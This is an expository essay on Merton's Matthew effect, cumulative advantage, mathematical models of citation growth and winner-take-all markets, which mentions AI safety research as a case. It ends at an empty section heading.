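# Matthew Effects and Winner-Take-All Dynamics in Science Funding and Citation, with the Case of AI Safety

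## Merton's account of the Matthew effect and the cases behind it

The Matthew effect is the tendency in science for researchers who are already recognized to receive more recognition than others for work of comparable quality. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given, and he shall have abundance." In the rest of the verse, those who have not lose even what they have. Social scientists now also use the term outside science for almost any process in which a present lead raises the chance or size of future gains. Cumulative advantage is a better name for this wider process, which can work through better laboratories or abler students, whereas Merton first used "Matthew effect" to describe the credit people get for equivalent work.

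In a winner-take-all market, rewards depend on relative rank, and a few people at the top take most of them. The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook observed that a small edge in performance in such markets can bring a very large difference in reward.

AI safety research is meant to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), evaluation of dangerous behaviour, and research on governance. Researchers publish at machine-learning conferences and on preprint servers, company websites and internet forums. AI companies fund some of the work by employing researchers themselves, and philanthropic foundations, governments and universities fund the rest. Merton wrote about physics, chemistry and medicine half a century earlier, so his evidence applies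 to AI safety only by analogy.

### Credit and visibility

Merton defined the Matthew effect as the tendency of scientists of considerable repute to gain more recognition for a particular contribution, while the profession withholds such recognition from scientists who have not yet made their mark. He considered it first as a matter of reward and then as a matter of communication, and reached a different conclusion about each.

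The Matthew effect rewards individuals unjustly, because two people do the same work and only one gets the credit. This affects their careers, since recognition in science leads to jobs, equipment and students. One Nobel laureate said that when a young scientist who has published only with a famous co-author applies for a post, the people hiring ask how much of the work was the applicant's own and how the applicant will manage outside the co-author's laboratory.

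Merton's second claim was a hypothesis that a contribution becomes more visible to other scientists when someone of high rank introduces it. This may help readers, since nobody can read everything. Merton cited a study in which an individual chemist read about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals. In psychology, about half of the research reports in the core journals were likely to be read or skimmed by no more than 1 percent of psychologists in the first couple of months. Readers therefore look for cues, and the author's name is an easy one to use. The American Psychological Association found that it accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' behaviour in selecting articles.

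A quick cue is useful only if it is also fairly accurate, and Merton gave reasons to think that an author's reputation was. He argued that eminent scientists learn early to tell important problems from merely solvable ones. Of 55 American Nobel laureates, 34 had worked in their youth under other laureates. Eminent scientists also discard papers that fall below their own standard, or have friends who make them do it. The molecular biologist Seymour Benzer recalled that Max Delbrück wrote to Benzer's wife, asking her to tell him to stop publishing so much. Readers who expect a paper to matter read it with more care and get more out of it, which confirms the expectation.

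This defence of the effect weakens the complaint that it is unfair. If eminent scientists publish better papers on average, they deserve part of the extra attention, so a gap in attention does not by itself prove injustice. Merton's figures on visibility come from the sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole, who asked more than 1,300 American physicists whose work they knew. Nobel laureates scored 85 percent, other members of the National Academy of Sciences 72, holders of lesser awards 38, and physicists without awards 17. Merton called this evidence tangential because it concerned each physicist's whole output. It also does not establish unfairness, since one would expect the same pattern if the prizes had simply gone to the people who did the best-known work.

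The two claims conflict when a famous scientist has helped with a paper that is mainly a student's work. One laureate told his interviewer that if he left his name off such a paper, it might go unread, but if he put it on, people might notice the work and the student would not get enough of the credit.

Merton thought the second process became harmful when it turned into an "idol of authority", with scientists no longer using a name to find work worth examining but relying on it instead of examining the work. This breaks the norm of universalism, that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal standards whoever makes it, and holds back knowledge as well as careers. In one of his historical cases, the Royal Society rejected John Waterston's paper on molecular velocity, later a classic, as "nothing but nonsense". He also cited Gregor Mendel, who met so little response to his papers on heredity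 that he refused to publish his further results, and Joseph Fourier, who waited 13 years for the French Academy to publish his work on the propagation of heat.

These stories show good papers faring badly, but not that a better-known author would have done better with them. Lord Rayleigh's experience comes closer to showing that. His name was missing from a manuscript he had sent to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, and the committee rejected it as the work of a crank. When the committee learned who had written it, it found that the paper had merits after all. Only the name changed, as it would in an experiment, but the case covers just one paper and one committee. Merton admitted that next to nothing was known about how often editors and referees behaved like this, and that the subject remained "largely a matter of anecdote and heavily motivated gossip".

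### What the laureates said

Most of Merton's evidence on credit came from interviews that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman conducted in the early 1960s for her doctoral dissertation at Columbia University. She spoke in detail with 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States, and later based her book *Scientific Elite* on these interviews. The laureates repeatedly observed, as one physicist among them put it, that the world tends to give the credit to people who are already famous.

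They noticed it mainly in joint papers and in independent discoveries of the same thing. Merton wrote in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that to claim recognition is skewed towards established scientists, one has to compare contributions that are identical, or at least much the same. Both situations roughly meet this requirement, because co-authors share one paper and independent discoverers have separate papers with nearly the same content.

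The testimony about joint papers was consistent. A chemist said that people who saw his name on a paper remembered it and forgot the others. A laureate in medicine admitted that as a reader he too noticed the familiar name, even when it came last, and that if he recognised nobody, he checked the acknowledgements to see whose laboratory the work had come from. Some laureates tried to correct for this by taking their names off papers or listing a junior colleague first. Zuckerman found that they put junior colleagues first much more often after winning the prize. This may not have helped much, since one laureate said that if his name came first, everyone took the others for technicians, and if it came last, people gave him the credit anyway. The damage to the junior author can be temporary, since scientists who go on to do good independent work tend to get credit later for the earlier joint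 work.

Merton reported a sharper case in 1988. The population geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby had published two papers back to back in a journal, one describing a method and the other applying it to natural populations. They had done all the work together and alternated the order of their names. The application paper, with Lewontin first, received about 525 citations, and the method paper, with Hubby first, about 310. Lewontin was already well known among population geneticists and Hubby was not, and the two men concluded that readers had assumed Lewontin was the senior partner. That may be right, but population geneticists could also have had more use for a result about natural populations than for a laboratory method.

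Merton had long been interested in multiple discovery, in which scientists working separately reach the same result. He had counted at least 32 cases involving the physicist Lord Kelvin alone, and found that it took 30 other men to contribute what Kelvin did. When the discoverers differ in rank, he argued, the better-known one ordinarily gets the recognition. His strongest example was a physics laureate who had experienced both sides. Early in his career, the laureate was irritated to see a famous man praised for something he had also worked out himself. Once he was famous, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton called this a rough justice made of two injustices, but added in a note that it applies only to those who eventually succeed.

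Another of Merton's examples is weaker. A laureate recalled a man who had an idea for an experiment but could not find anyone to carry it out. Others later did the experiment, became famous and won the Nobel Prize, while he became "a footnote". Merton rightly offered this as only an approximation to the pattern, since the winners, unlike the first man, had done the experiment.

Gaps in recognition can arise without any misjudgement. The French Academy has 40 seats, and Descartes, Molière, Rousseau, Flaubert and Proust never held one. Merton borrowed the phrase "the forty-first chair" for people who are as good as those honoured but miss out because places are limited. His scientific examples included Josiah Willard Gibbs, Dmitri Mendeleev and Oswald Avery, none of whom received a Nobel Prize. Merton thought the Nobel committees had mostly avoided honouring poor work, but any committee has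 to leave out good work when a generation produces more of it than there are prizes. Because laureates keep their title for life, a narrow decision in one year creates a difference in standing that lasts for decades.

### How far winners can testify

Merton saw the interviews as particularly credible because the laureates were describing a bias in their own favour, whereas people who complain that others took their credit have an obvious motive. The interviews also include details that citation counts lack, such as how a reader scans a list of authors or why a professor withdraws his name. Warren Hagstrom heard similar reports when he studied a cross-section of less eminent scientists.

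Still, a laureate cannot say how large the effect is. He knows that he received credit for a joint paper, but not how much credit the same paper would have received under another name, and he is relying on his own judgement that his colleague's contribution was comparable. He may also understate his own part out of modesty, which is easier for someone with a Nobel Prize. A more serious problem is that everyone in Zuckerman's sample had eventually succeeded, so any neglect they met when young had not ended their careers. The effect would have been worst for scientists who left research because nobody noticed their work, and a study of laureates could not include them.

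Merton's own paper became an example of misallocated credit. When he reprinted it in 1973, he wrote that he had drawn on Zuckerman's material so heavily that she should have been a coauthor, and he repeated this in a footnote in 1988. The origin of the term was also disputed. Two letters to *Physics Today* in January 2005 suggested that the chemists Louis and Mary Fieser had used it decades before Merton. Mermin (2005), in *Proper Citation of the Matthew Effect*, checked their textbook and found the verse from Matthew in a footnote to a rule about which carbon atom loses hydrogen when an alcohol loses water. The Fiesers had not applied it to scientists, and Merton had already mentioned the footnote, as a joke, in 1968.

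### Careers, universities and the brakes on accumulation

Merton's 1968 paper dealt mostly with credit for single contributions and gave cumulative advantage one short section. He made cumulative advantage his main subject in 1988. The term describes how scientists who do well early, through ability or by chance, get better positions and more resources, which help them do well again and widen the gap between them and other scientists.

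Merton was especially worried about the start of this process. Schools sort children by age and then reward those who are bright for their age, a practice that the physician Alan Gregg had criticised as a bias towards precocity. Slow developers look mediocre beside quicker classmates, teachers treat them as mediocre, and many come to believe they are. Merton added that a late bloomer from a wealthy family goes to college anyway and may show ability there, while a poor one without a scholarship drops out. Hardly anyone had measured how much talent was lost this way. In a sample of 120 university physicists, the Coles found 30 who had started slowly, five of whom later became highly productive. Merton remarked that whether to write "only" five or "as many as" 17 percent is a matter of judgement. The figure leaves out everyone who had given up before becoming a university physicist.

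For scientists already at work, Merton cited Paul Allison and John Stewart, who grouped some 2,000 American scientists by career age and found that both publications and citations were more unequally distributed in the older groups. This fits cumulative advantage, but the study compared different people at one point in time. When Allison and two other colleagues later followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists, inequality in publication grew as each cohort aged, but inequality in citation rates did not. Merton reported the discrepancy but had no explanation for it. The discrepancy matters because citations are a closer measure than publications of recognition, which the Matthew effect is supposed to distort.

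Universities were unequal in the same way. When they did their prize-winning research, 49 percent of the future American laureates who worked in universities were at Harvard, Columbia, Rockefeller, Berkeley or Chicago, which together employed less than 3 percent of the country's university faculty. These five also kept 70 percent of the future laureates they had trained, compared with 28 percent of their other doctoral graduates. Merton took this as a sign that rich institutions spot talent and retain it. These figures don't show how much of the laureates' later success came from their talent and how much from where they worked.

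If advantage feeds on itself, a few universities ought by now to have nearly everything. Merton asked why they do not, and offered some answers that he called speculation:

- Too much talent in one department can drive people out. Ambitious young scientists may not want to work in a master's shadow, and some masters do not want brilliant young rivals next door.
- Even a rich university has poor departments. A smaller one can put its money into a single field and attract first-rate people there.
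- Voters and legislators may object to a few centres taking most of the public money, and governments then spread it more widely.

Two figures in Merton's papers hint that something like this was happening. According to a source he cited in 1968, ten institutions received 38 percent of federal support in 1962. In 1981, ten universities received about 28 percent of federal money for academic research and development. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of spending, so the fall is suggestive at best, but it is not the runaway growth that the verse from Matthew suggests.

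### The Matilda effect

The historian Margaret Rossiter, in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science* (1993), took up the other half of the verse, about those who have little and lose it. Merton's readers had mostly used his term for the over-recognition of people at the top. Rossiter argued that the under-recognition of women in science was systematic enough to need its own name. She called it the Matilda effect, after Matilda Joslyn Gage, a nineteenth-century American suffragist who had described how men profited from women's work and whom historians had since largely forgotten. Rossiter also objected to Merton's tone, because he had shown that science misallocates credit and then explained how functional this was instead of deploring it.

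Several of her cases are of the types Merton had asked for. In 1905 Nettie Stevens of Bryn Mawr College and Edwin Wilson of Columbia each discovered that chromosomes determine sex, but the textbooks credited Wilson. Agnes Pockels, who had no scientific education, sent Lord Rayleigh her observations on surface tension in 1890. He arranged for their publication, but he generally gets the credit for the discovery. Frieda Robscheit-Robbins worked with the pathologist George Whipple for thirty years and co-authored nearly all his publications. The 1934 Nobel Prize went to Whipple and two men at other institutions, and Whipple shared his money with her and two other assistants. Lise Meitner, after decades of work with Otto Hahn, recognised in 1939 that they had produced nuclear fission, but Hahn alone received the prize for it.

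In most of these pairs the man also had the higher rank or the better-placed post, so the cases cannot separate a bias against women from the ordinary Matthew effect. An experiment can separate the two by changing only the author's apparent sex. Smithsonian Magazine describes a 2013 study in which both men and women judged research papers by men to be stronger than papers by women. This suggests a disadvantage that does not depend on a lack of earlier achievements, which Merton's reputation-based account leaves out.

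In a 1979 book, Jonathan Cole argued that science treated women fairly. He held that women who earned doctorates in 1957 deserved their lower ranks because they had published less and been cited less than their male peers. Rossiter disagreed, and reported that most critics were unconvinced. Cole's reasoning works only if citations measure merit, but they partly measure status if status influences who gets cited. According to Rossiter, researchers agree that a few papers and authors collect far more citations than the rest, but disagree about whether those authors are better scientists or just in better positions.

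### Measuring inequality, and what the measures miss

Two numbers commonly describe how unequal a distribution is. The top share is the fraction of all citations or money that goes to a stated top group; the 28 percent of federal research money that went to ten universities is an example. It is easy to grasp, but it ignores how the remainder is divided among everyone else. The Gini coefficient takes the whole distribution into account. For $n$ people who hold amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$, it is

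$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between every pair of people, divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when everybody has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything.

Both numbers measure proportions, so they can stay the same while a gap grows. *What Is the Matthew Effect?*, the first chapter of Rigney's book *The Matthew Effect*, gives the example of two savers who each earn 10 percent a year, one starting with $1,000 and the other with $100. After ten years they have $2,594 and $259. The gap has grown from $900 to $2,335, which Rigney calls a relative Matthew effect. In an absolute one, the poorer party loses. But the richer saver's share of the money stays at 91 percent, and the Gini coefficient stays at 0.41.

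More seriously, we can't tell from either number how the inequality came about. Suppose a field has 100 scientists, ten with 100 citations each and ninety with 10 each. The top tenth then holds 53 percent of all citations, and the Gini coefficient is 0.43. At least three histories could lead to this result.

Three situations could produce the same citation table for a field of 100 researchers in which ten are cited far more than the rest. In the first, the ten are more able or work harder. Each of them has written ten good papers, everyone else has written one, and every paper in the field has earned ten citations. In the second, all 100 are equally able and have written one paper each, but ten of them happened to choose a question whose answer the whole field turned out to need. Only the third involves a Matthew effect. Each researcher has written one paper, all the papers are equally good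 and useful, and readers cite ten of them more because they already know the authors' names.

In the five years before they won the prize, Nobel laureates were cited 30 times as often as the average author in the citation index. The prize cannot explain citations that came before it, but reputation or better work could. Merton also cited a study by Stephen Cole that tried to separate these explanations. Cole compared physicists' papers of roughly equal quality and found that those by authors with greater reputations won recognition sooner. But he judged quality by how many citations a paper eventually received, and reputation may have influenced those too.

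The third history differs from the others because it involves a status effect, a change in how people judge or cite the same piece of work because of who made it. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) used citation records to study articles that scientists had published before winning a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research. The appointment cannot improve the text of an article already published. If the article's citations then rise above those of a closely matched article by someone who was not appointed, the most likely reason is the author's new standing.

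## Mathematical models of cumulative advantage

Small random differences between two papers can become large and lasting even when the papers start out equal. The simplest model of this is the Pólya urn, which George Pólya introduced partly to describe the spread of infectious disease. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. If the colours stand for two equally good papers and the balls for their citations, each citation a paper receives makes it more likely to receive the next.

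### The Pólya urn

On the first draw, red has a chance of 1/2. If red comes up, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of red rises to 2/3. Another red raises it to 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the probability of three heads in a row with a fair coin. Two reds and a black can come in three different orders, each with probability 1/12, for a total of 1/4. After three draws the urn holds five balls, and it is equally likely to contain one, two, three or four red ones. All possible numbers of red balls remain equally likely as the draws continue, so after 98 draws, an urn of 100 balls is as likely to contain 1 red ball as 50 or 99.

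The shares also settle down. If an urn holds 70 red and 30 black balls, the next draw moves the red share to either 70.3 or 69.3 percent, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 70. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the general result that the red share approaches a limit, but the limit itself is random. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the red share is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so in half of all runs one colour finishes with more than three quarters of the balls. Early draws matter most, and the colour that comes up first has a 3/4 chance of finishing in the majority. Chance matters much less if the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, which reduces the standard deviation of the final share from 29 percentage points to 11.

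On average, this kind of feedback preserves the share the leader got from early luck, while the gap in the number of balls keeps growing.

A small change to the rule gives a very different long-run result. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour, Pemantle reports a theorem that each colour's share always converges to one half. With these numbers, however, the expected lead in share halves only when the number of draws has grown by a factor of about $10^{150}$. A weak force towards equality can therefore determine the eventual outcome without making any difference within anyone's career.

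### Who gets the next citation

Science keeps producing new papers, so an urn model of citation has to allow new colours. Herbert Simon's 1955 model adds one item at each step. The item has a small probability of being a new type, and otherwise it copies the type of an existing item chosen at random. Simon applied the model to subjects including word frequencies and city sizes. In 1965 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price found that most papers receive few citations and a few receive very many, and in 1976 he used a version of Simon's model to explain this pattern.

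Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, sets out Price's model in a slightly more general form. Each new paper cites $m$ earlier papers on average. The chance that a citation goes to a particular paper is proportional to $k + r$, where $k$ is the number of citations the paper already has and $r$ is a positive constant. Without $r$, a new paper would have no citations and therefore no chance of getting any. When there are $n$ papers, they have about $nm$ citations between them, so the chance is

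$$\Pi(k) = \frac{k+r}{n(m+r)}$$

Take a field of 1,000 papers with $m = 10$ and $r = 1$, the value Price chose. A paper with 99 citations then has a 1 in 110 chance of getting the next citation, and a paper with none has a chance of 1 in 11,000. Since each new paper hands out $m$ citations, the expected growth of a paper's count follows the rate equation

$$\frac{dk}{dn} = \frac{m(k+r)}{n(m+r)}$$

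To find how citations end up distributed, let $p_k$ be the fraction of papers with exactly $k$ citations once the fractions have stopped changing. Each new paper must then raise the number of papers with $k$ citations by $p_k$. Papers with $k-1$ citations enter this group when they gain one, and papers with $k$ citations leave it when they gain one:

$$p_k = \frac{m}{m+r}\Big[(k-1+r)\,p_{k-1} - (k+r)\,p_k\Big]$$

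Collecting the terms in $p_k$ gives

$$\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \frac{k-1+r}{k+1+r+r/m}$$

The denominator is larger than the numerator by $2 + r/m$. For large $k$ the ratio is therefore close to $1 - (2 + r/m)/k$, and a quantity that shrinks in this way falls off as a power of $k$:

$$p_k \sim k^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 2 + \frac{r}{m}$$

This distribution is a power law, in which very high counts are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. For $m = 10$ and $r = 1$, the exponent is 2.1. Among highly cited papers, about one in 13 of those above a given citation count also exceeds ten times that count. The model also predicts that 52 percent of papers have no citations, although the average is ten.

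The exponent depends heavily on $r$, and theory gives little guidance about its value. According to *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the exponent for real citations is about 3, and papers in the Science Citation Index had 8.6 citations on average, so $r$ would also have to be about 8.6. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert independently arrived at a similar model in 1999 while studying the web. They called the mechanism preferential attachment and assumed in effect that $r = m$, which gives an exponent of exactly 3. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* treats "preferential attachment", "cumulative advantage" and "Matthew effect" as names for the same process. But Merton's definition depends on authors and the quality of papers, neither of which is included in Price's rule.

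In Price's model, a paper with 20 citations is about twice as likely to get the next one as a paper with 10. If the chance rises faster than in proportion to past citations, the leader's share tends to grow, and in a large enough network one paper eventually gets nearly all the citations. Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, reports that in large studies of citations to papers and patents, the chance rose roughly as the citation count to the power 1.25. A paper with twice as many citations as its rival would then get 70 percent of the citations that go to either of them, instead of the 67 percent it would get in Price's model. Such a weak departure from proportionality can leave the power law intact over a very wide range of network sizes.

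### The advantage of being first

Solving the rate equation for the $i$-th paper in a field, which starts with no citations, gives

$$k_i(n) = r\left[\left(\frac{n}{i}\right)^{m/(m+r)} - 1\right]$$

The formula includes a paper's place in the order of publication but nothing about its content. With $m = 10$ and $r = 1$, the expected number of citations is about 65 for the 10th of 1,000 papers and about 0.9 for the 500th. When the field reaches 2,000 papers, these figures rise to about 122 and 2.5. The later paper never catches up, because the earlier one already had more citations when the later one appeared and keeps gaining them faster.

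Newman tested this prediction on 2,407 papers about the theory of networks, published between 1998 and 2008. The earliest tenth of the papers had received 101 citations each on average, the second tenth 26, and the last tenth 0.08. Newman had already set the model's two parameters using the overall distribution of citations, and the predicted curve for average citations still fitted well. Newman concluded that a scientist who wants citations may do better to write the first paper in a field than the best one. But Newman assembled the sample from five early, well-cited papers and the papers that cited them, which gave early work some advantage from the start. The first papers in a field may also deserve their citations for having opened it up.

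Papers on strange matter, a topic in particle physics, showed the effect over 24 years, although those from around 1999 to 2001 received more citations than the model predicted. Papers on adult neural stem cells did not show it. Newman's explanation was that they belonged to a larger, older literature on neural stem cells, so the earliest of them were not the first papers in their field.

Even in network theory, some late papers were cited far more than expected. Newman compared each paper with others published at about the same time. The most cited paper, with 2,623 citations, was 7.1 standard deviations above the average for its date, but a 2006 paper with only 63 citations was 7.2 above. The pure model predicts almost no late successes this large.

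Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues (2016), in *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage*, showed that the first type to appear grows larger than Simon had realised. If new types appear with probability $\rho$, the first ends up about $1/\rho$ times as large as the power law implies, or 100 times when $\rho$ is 0.01. For later types, arrival order is a poor predictor of final rank. From about the tenth type onwards, the range of final ranks that covers 95 percent of simulated runs spans two orders of magnitude. About half of all types never grow beyond their first item.

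Dodds and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 692 papers on scale-free networks. Barabási and Albert's founding paper had 9.8 times as many citations as the trend among the other papers predicted, which gives an estimate of about 0.10 for $\rho$. The slope of the trend gives a second estimate of 0.11, but with an error of 0.09, so the agreement between the two is weak evidence for the model.

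A similar pattern appears in AI research. In *Constructing BERT Models*, Cao and Li (2026) studied 4,208 papers related to BERT, a language model released in 2018 that inspired many variants. They traced which variants built on which and found that papers on later generations received fewer citations, even after adjusting for year of publication. Cao and Li call this a first-mover advantage, but they had expected it because later models are more derivative. Less original papers could receive fewer citations even if existing citations did not attract new ones.

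### Fitness and ageing

In Price's model, only luck separates two papers published at the same time. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, gave each paper or web page a fixed number $\eta$, its fitness, and made the chance of a new link proportional to fitness multiplied by the links it already has. An item that joins the network at time $t_0$ with $m$ links then grows as

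$$k(t) = m\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{\eta/C}$$

where $C$ depends on how fitness varies across the network. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, $C$ is 1.255.

In one example, a paper with fitness 0.45 arrives at step 10 and another with fitness 0.9 arrives at step 100. The older paper's citations grow with exponent 0.36 and the newer one's with exponent 0.72. The newer paper starts behind, catches up at step 1,000 and leads from then on. If all papers have equal fitness, every paper's exponent is 1/2 and the older paper always keeps its lead.

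Differences in fitness can also concentrate links heavily in one item. In *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, Bianconi and Barabási found that the model has three regimes, depending on the distribution of fitness. In one the first mover leads, in another fitter items overtake older ones, and in the third a single item holds a fixed share of all links however large the network becomes. The third regime is a form of winner-take-all in which the fittest item wins, whether or not it arrived first.

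Papers also go out of date. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combined fitness and preferential attachment with ageing. If $A(t)$ describes how interest in a paper changes with its age, the rate of growth is

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \eta\,A(t)\,(k+r)$$

When $A$ is scaled to sum to 1 over the paper's lifetime, the final number of citations is $r(e^{\eta} - 1)$. With $r = 10$, a paper of fitness 1 ends with about 17 citations and one of fitness 2 with about 64. Feedback still operates, but it magnifies an initial difference in fitness, and an early paper no longer collects citations forever.

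Wang and colleagues found that papers with the same number of citations after five years went on to have widely different long-term impact. This is hard to explain with Price's model, in which papers of the same age and citation count have equal prospects and only chance can make their later citations differ.

Golosovsky points out that the improved model needs three fitted numbers for every paper, one for fitness and two for ageing, and still assumes that attachment is proportional, although citation data suggest it is steeper. Calling fitness "quality" is also risky, because researchers estimate it from the citations a paper has received. Anything that steadily attracts citations raises the estimate, including a famous author or a popular topic, so a late paper can overtake an earlier one in this model without being better. Bianconi and Barabási themselves attributed the success of some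 web pages to a mixture of good content and marketing.

### Strict cumulative advantage and weaker forms

The sociologists Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich, in their 2006 review *Cumulative Advantage as a Mechanism for Inequality*, pointed out that researchers had been using one term for several processes. In the strict form, which goes back to Merton and Price, what someone has now directly affects how much they gain next. If $Y_t$ is a researcher's citation total in year $t$, then

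$$Y_{t+1} - Y_t = \gamma Y_t$$

where $\gamma$ is the growth rate, as with compound interest.

In weaker forms of cumulative advantage, members of a favoured group benefit repeatedly, regardless of what they have already accumulated. DiPrete and Eirich associated this usage with Peter Blau and Otis Dudley Duncan, who studied occupational careers in the United States. Black men tended to start from poorer families and get less schooling, and then gained less from the schooling they had. These disadvantages add up over a lifetime, and would do so even if none caused the next.

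Over a short period, the two kinds of process can look almost the same. Suppose one researcher has 100 citations and another has 50. If both totals grow by 10 percent a year, the gap widens from 50 to 55 and then to 60.5. If the first researcher instead gains five more citations a year than the second because she works at a prestigious university, the gap goes from 50 to 55 to 60. After 20 years the gaps would be about 336 and 150, but few researchers' circumstances stay the same for that long. Moving the second researcher to an equally prestigious university would stop the gap from growing if the university's prestige were the cause, but not under strict cumulative advantage, where the existing difference in citations keeps widening the gap.

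### Feedback or fixed differences

A skewed distribution does not prove that success breeds success. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes an old argument in which someone types letters and spaces at random. The frequencies of the resulting "words" follow a power law, although no word becomes more likely because it has appeared before.

A process without feedback can match even the urn's probabilities. Suppose that a machine picks a number $p$ at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and tosses it repeatedly. Averaged over all values of $p$, the probability of three heads in a row is 1/4, and the probability of heads, heads, tails in that order is 1/12. Both match the urn, as does the probability of every longer sequence. Pemantle derives this from the fact that the order of the colours does not affect a sequence's probability. Bayesian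 statisticians use this equivalence, and *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) describes processes like the urn as perhaps their main tool for building predictive models. The equivalence is a problem for anyone studying success, because researchers cannot tell from the results alone, even for thousands of urns and coins, whether each draw changed the probabilities for the next or the probabilities were fixed from the start.

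Golosovsky found a similar result for citations, using a model in which each paper has a fixed fitness and receives citations at random, at a rate that depends only on its fitness and age. Papers with many citations still tend to gain more, because they are mostly the fit ones. If fitness varies widely, the expected number of new citations among papers with $k$ citations is close to proportional to $k + 1$, which is Price's rule with $r = 1$. A simulation of 400,000 papers confirmed this and gave values of $r$ between 0.7 and 1. One would therefore expect well-cited papers to gain more citations with or without feedback.

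Some data count against feedback as the only cause. Direct measurements of $r$ are usually around 1, while an exponent of 3 requires $r$ to be about as large as $m$. Price's model also predicts that papers of the same age will have similar citation histories and a narrow spread of totals. Golosovsky reports that real histories diverge strongly, and that some papers attract little notice for years before their citations accelerate. Differences in fitness explain these facts more easily, but a model with both fitness differences and feedback can fit them too.

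Researchers can tell the explanations apart only by observing what happens to the same paper when its past citations change, or by tracing how citing authors found it. The predictions differ as follows.

| Observation | With feedback from past citations | With fixed fitness alone |
|---|---|---|
| The same papers start again in several separate populations of readers | Different papers come out ahead in different populations | Roughly the same papers come out ahead every time |
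| Someone gives randomly chosen papers extra visible citations | These papers gain more citations afterwards | Later citations stay the same |
| A paper has an unusually good year by chance | The following years also tend to be better | Citations return to the rate expected for its fitness and age |
| Researchers trace how citing authors found a paper | Many found it through its citation count or other papers' reference lists | They found it independently of earlier citations |

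Citation records allow only rough versions of these tests. A paper may have a run of good years because its topic has become more important, which would mean that its fitness has changed. Golosovsky's earlier work on citation networks suggests that authors find papers in the reference lists of papers they already cite, and are especially likely to cite one that appears in several of those lists. This would give well-cited papers an advantage even if nobody looked at citation counts. But a paper may also appear in several lists because it is the most useful one on the subject.

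Experiments can avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which items get a head start. In the Music Lab experiment, for example, separate groups of listeners chose from the same songs. Researchers cannot repeat the citation history of published papers, so the closest substitute is an outside event, such as the appointments that Azoulay and colleagues studied. Such events can reveal a status effect, but they do not test Price's rule directly, because they change the author's reputation first and the citation count only afterwards.

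## Winner-take-all markets and races for priority

Winner-take-all markets can produce very unequal rewards even when nobody starts with an advantage and past success plays no part. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained these markets by performers' ability to reach a huge audience cheaply, while the economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook explained them by contests that reward people by rank.

### Rosen's superstars

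In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Rosen gave two reasons why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. First, a performer can often serve many more customers at little extra cost, as a singer does by selling recordings. Second, a lesser performance is a poor substitute for a better one, because hearing several mediocre singers is not as good as hearing a great one. The best singer can therefore charge more and still attract most of the audience.

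A simplified version of the model shows how much the size of the audience matters. Suppose a singer sells $m$ recordings at price $p$, and supplying them costs $m^a$, where $a$ is greater than 1. If she chooses $m$ to make her profit $pm - m^a$ as large as possible, her earnings are proportional to

$$p^{a/(a-1)}$$

When costs rise steeply ($a = 2$), a singer whose recordings fetch a 10 percent higher price earns 21 percent more. When copying is cheap ($a = 1.1$), she earns almost three times as much, mainly because she sells far more recordings.

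In Rosen's model, the difference in price can also be larger than the difference in talent, because a concert takes up the listener's time as well as money. If a concert is worth $10 to a listener and takes up $8 worth of time, the listener will pay at most $2 for a ticket. A concert that is 10 percent better is worth $11, so the listener will pay up to $3, or 50 percent more. But Perri (2014) argues in *Substitution and superstars* that Rosen's model does not need imperfect substitution, since earnings rise faster than talent simply because more talented people produce more. The calculation with cheap copying supports this, as it would work even if price rose only in proportion to talent.

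Both of Rosen's conditions seem to apply to scientific papers, which cost almost nothing to copy and compete for readers who have little time. A slightly better paper could therefore attract far more attention than its rivals if readers can tell it is better. If they judge by the author's name instead, the same process magnifies differences in reputation.

### Reward by rank

Frank and Cook's *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) argued that winner-take-all markets had spread far beyond sport and entertainment. Rewards in these markets depend on rank, so a sprinter who gets faster wins nothing more if all her rivals improve by the same amount. Such markets can exist even when the winner's work isn't cheap to copy. For example, two companies fighting over $100 million in court will each pay a great deal for a slightly better lawyer, because only one of them can win.

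In The American Prospect, Frank listed law, journalism, consulting, investment banking and even universities among the fields that had changed in this way. Frank and Cook attributed the change to technology, trade and social norms in *Winner-Take-All Markets*. Their encyclopedia entry, *Winner-Take-All Society*, described how lower trade barriers, better communications, the use of English in business and a shared popular culture had created a global marketplace, where the best performer in one city could compete with the best in every other.

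Apart from inequality, their main complaint was that these contests waste talent and money. *When Winners Take All* (Darden School of Business, 2014) compares overcrowding in these contests to a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each ignores the cost to the others.

### Too many contestants

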